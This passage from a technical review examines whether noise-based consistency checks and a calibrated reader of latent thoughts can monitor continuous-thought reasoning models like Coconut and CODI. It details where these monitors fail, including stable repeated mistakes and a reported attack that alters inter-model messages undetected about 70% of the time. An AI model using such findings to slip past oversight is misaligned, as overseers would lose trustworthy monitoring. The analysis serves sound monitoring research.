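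These measures describe the shape of a group of vectors but not its position, which a trained network can also use. The reward model for whole runs and the small networks trained on CODI's thoughts both separated correct runs from incorrect ones better than chance. So the thoughts contain information about success that these simple statistics don't capture.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with two controls. One follows Coconut's training curriculum but fills the thought positions with fixed, learned "pause" tokens, so the model never feeds a hidden state back as input. The other is Coconut trained on a mixed curriculum, which draws examples from other stages 30% of the time. They trained all four with GPT-2 and with Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, then removed the thoughts at inference. Each cell gives the accuracy with thoughts, then without them.

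| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |

On GSM8K, Coconut's accuracy without latent thoughts is close to the 6.4% it had with pure noise. On ProsQA, Coconut does just as well without the thoughts as with them, so agreement between noisy runs there is poor evidence about how it reached its answer. Removing the thoughts improved arithmetic accuracy in the GPT-2 model with the mixed curriculum.

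The controls also weaken the case that the thoughts perform a search. On ProsQA, the pause-token model showed the same pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as breadth-first search. On GSM8K, its thought positions yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The pause-token model has no feedback, so these patterns can't be evidence that feedback performs the reasoning.

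Removing a state may not reveal its role, because the network may still reach the answer by another route. Aswal and colleagues therefore also transplanted states between questions. They ran the model on a different question, inserted states from the original question at chosen positions, and measured how far the output returned to the original. On ProsQA, inserting the thoughts recovered almost nothing, while inserting the states from the question's own words worked well. On GSM8K with GPT-2, inserting all the thoughts together had the strongest effect for both Coconut and CODI. With Llama, it still worked for CODI but had a negligible effect for Coconut. CODI on arithmetic is therefore the most promising of these cases for a monitor based on latent noise.

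### Noise that misses the sensitive directions

Even when a model's answer depends on its thoughts, most directions in a thought vector may have little effect on that answer. Aswal and colleagues calculated how the loss changes with each component of a thought and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the squared gradient. On GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, CODI had about 36 such directions on GSM8K and Coconut had about 127. Erasing those directions from the thought lowered accuracy on GSM8K, but erasing the same number of random directions had no effect.

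This may explain why CODI tolerates so much noise. Wang, Zhou and colleagues scaled their noise to the length of each thought vector. On GPT-2, noise as long as the vector lowered CODI's accuracy by only about three points, but noise twice as long lowered it from 42.3% to 18.1%.

A rough calculation agrees with the accuracy figures. Noise of equal strength in all directions puts about $36/768 \approx 4.7\%$ of its squared length, or 22% of its length, into the sensitive directions. Aswal and colleagues found that about 31% of the length of CODI's thoughts lies there. When the noise is as long as the thought overall, the thought is therefore about 1.4 times as long as the noise in these directions. When the noise is twice as long, the ratio falls to 0.7. The agreement could be partly luck, because the two groups used separately trained models and part of the 31% may be the same for every question.

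Turning up the noise is a poor solution. When Aswal and colleagues multiplied the sensitive part of a thought by up to 100, GSM8K answers changed about as often as when they multiplied random directions. Strong perturbations probably change answers through general damage, which may not depend on how secure the reasoning was.

A more precise monitor could add noise only in the sensitive directions. Finding these directions wouldn't require the correct answers, because Aswal and colleagues got nearly identical results with gradients for the model's own predicted answer. They didn't test whether the resulting disagreement predicts errors.

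### Chess moves with random thoughts

The most extreme result comes from Kshirsagar's chess model. Kshirsagar replaced its four thoughts in several ways, both before and after reinforcement learning, and counted how many moves were legal:

| Contents of the four thought positions | Before, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
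| One average thought for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zero vectors | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

Random vectors worked about as well as the real thoughts, and even with 1,000 boards the difference was not statistically significant. The collapse with zero vectors doesn't show that content matters, because the random vectors also had no relevant content. Zero vectors never appeared in the model's training, so a monitor that used them as perturbations would measure how well the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

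The thoughts were also nearly the same across different boards, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. They could still carry useful information, since about 9% of each vector's length could be specific to the board. In Coconut on ProsQA, the sensitive directions hold only about 3% of a thought's length. The replacement tests are better evidence for Kshirsagar's conclusion that training stored the improvement in the weights rather than in what the thoughts compute for each board.

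Repeated mistakes matter most for a consistency monitor. After reinforcement learning, the model chose the same move with random thoughts as with its own on 91 of 100 boards. Only 58 of its normal moves were legal, so it must have repeated at least 33 of the 42 illegal ones. On one board before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly declared checkmate with its own thoughts and with three of the replacements. With random vectors, it moved its king into check. All five runs missed a legal knight move for Black, yet four matching answers out of five would look like strong agreement.

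These results come from a single training run in one domain. Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a latent reasoner trained on mathematics. Substituting random vectors of matching length lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19. Those tests used only problems that Switch had solved with its latent steps, so its accuracy could only fall, but they suggest that thoughts matter more in some models than in this one.

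### Certainty, exploration and tolerance of noise

Zou and colleagues offer a theory of why tolerance might vary by task. They start from Coconut's uneven results, 97.0% on ProsQA but 34.1% on GSM8K, and argue that search and exact calculation require opposite levels of certainty. Their measure of certainty, the *Symbolic Index*, is the probability of the most likely next token:

$$I = \max_u p(u \mid h, x).$$

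High certainty protects a calculation. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits, then

$$\Delta \geq \ln\frac{I}{1-I}.$$

An index of 0.99 guarantees a gap of at least 4.6, while an index of 0.6 guarantees only 0.4. A text model also removes small errors whenever it selects a token, whereas Coconut passes them on. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most $L$, and every step adds new noise with an average squared length of $v$, the average squared error after $M$ steps is at most

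$$v\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}.$$

Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but $L$ is only an upper limit on the growth. Over six steps, the bound is $2.6v$ for $L = 0.8$ and $18v$ for $L = 1.2$.

High certainty also limits search. Zou and colleagues treat an ideal explorer as one that gives equal probability to each of the $B$ valid next steps. The model's divergence from that ideal is at least

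$$\ln B + I\ln I + (1-I)\ln\frac{1-I}{B-1}.$$

With four valid steps, this is 0 at an index of 0.25, 0.14 at 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.97.

Zou and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell as soon as they added noise to its hidden states, whereas a text model's accuracy held steady until the noise passed a threshold. The comparison is biased in the text model's favour, because they added its noise just before the output. Under the same noise, Coconut lost much less accuracy on ProsQA than on GSM8K. They suggest that search tolerates small deviations, while arithmetic needs an exact state.

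The theory doesn't firmly connect certainty to noise tolerance. The first formula gives only a minimum gap, and that minimum is zero or negative when the index is 0.5 or lower, as it was for Coconut on GSM8K. The gap can still be large when the index is low. For example, if one word has a probability of 0.4 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.6 equally, the gap is 6.5. Coconut also never selects a word during its latent steps, so it's unclear what decision the gap would protect.

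A simpler explanation for the steady results on ProsQA is that noise in the thoughts has little to disrupt, since Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut solves the task equally well without them. Either way, the same noise scale can test a model severely on one task and barely at all on another. An operator who tuned the noise on arithmetic and then moved to logic puzzles would probably see more agreement, even if the model's answers were no more reliable.

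### Calibrated readings of latent states

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built the Calibrated Latent Reader, a small transformer that examines CODI's thoughts directly. It receives the thoughts so far, a question about them and, where needed, a list of candidate answers, but never the original maths problem. It predicts whether CODI will be right if it continues, whether CODI would be right if it stopped now, which of four numbers CODI will give, and whether a given value appears in the reference solution. For the GPT-2 version, they trained the reader on 20,000 problems, using CODI's actual outcomes as labels for the first three tasks.

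They then calibrate the predictions with a separate set of labelled problems. An answer with predicted probability $p(a)$ gets a score of $1-p(a)$, so a high score means the reader thought it unlikely. They sort the scores of the true answers and use the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as a cut-off, where $n$ is the number of problems and $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 250 problems and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 226th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the reader later returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. This procedure, called *conformal prediction*, guarantees that at least 90% of the returned sets contain the true answer on average, provided the new problems come from the same source as the calibration problems. (This literature calls that percentage "coverage", which gives the word a third meaning.)

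On GPT-2, the reader picked CODI's final answer from four candidates 76.1% of the time, versus 65.4% for the best simple probe and 35.9% for the reader without access to the thoughts. Its sets contained the answer 91.6% of the time and averaged 1.49 candidates. The task counts whatever CODI outputs as the true answer, so a set with one candidate can be a confident prediction of a wrong answer.

The new design had no advantage in predicting correctness, which is closer to a monitor's job. Its AUROC for predicting whether CODI would be right if it stopped, averaged over the latent steps, was 0.83 on GPT-2 and 0.82 on Llama. A simple network that read the same thoughts reached 0.86 and 0.85. These scores are above the maximum of about 0.75 that answer entropy reached in the noisy CODI runs by Ouali and colleagues. The tests differ, but reading the thoughts looks at least competitive with perturbing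 them.

The 90% guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for a yes-or-no prediction. It would hold even if an operator learned nothing from 80% of the sets, because they contained both "right" and "wrong", and could not trust the other 20%, because they contained a single answer that was correct only half the time. The truth would be in all of the first group and half of the second, which is 90% of all sets.

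A successful reading does not show that the thoughts caused the answer, because the reader may only be recognising the kind of problem CODI tends to fail. That is enough to predict errors as long as the problems stay similar. The sets contained the true answer 85–95% of the time in all 32 tests with other datasets, models or latent steps. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. In a related test, the reader detected 93% of altered messages between two copies of a language model, with about 5% false alarms. But an attacker with full access to the reader could change the receiver's answer undetected about 70% of the time by altering a message by 1% of its length.

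### Could stability show robust knowledge?

An answer that survives noise may be one the model knows well. Training may have stored a method so firmly in the weights that the model doesn't need a delicate chain of thoughts to apply it. The chess model offers some support. Reinforcement learning raised the share of moves that stayed the same under random thoughts from 82% to 91%, and the model also made more legal moves. In Jerge and Evans's experiments, arithmetic answers that all five noisy paths shared were usually right.

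But a model's mistakes can be just as stable as its correct answers. Accepting only the 91 moves that random thoughts left unchanged could have raised the trained chess model's share of legal moves from 58% to no more than 64%, because at most 58 of those moves were legal. Under pure noise, Coconut's answers were still fairly consistent but were right only 6.4% of the time. Stability is evidence of knowledge only to the extent that stable answers are right more often than unstable ones from the same model on the same kind of question.

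When the noisy runs agree, a control run could help to interpret the agreement. The operator could repeat the question with thoughts taken from an unrelated problem. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question and the weights, so the earlier agreement is no evidence that the latent reasoning was sound. If the answer changes, the model was using its thoughts and they withstood the noise, which is a better reason to trust the result. The control wouldn't catch a wrong method that the model uses in its thoughts every time.
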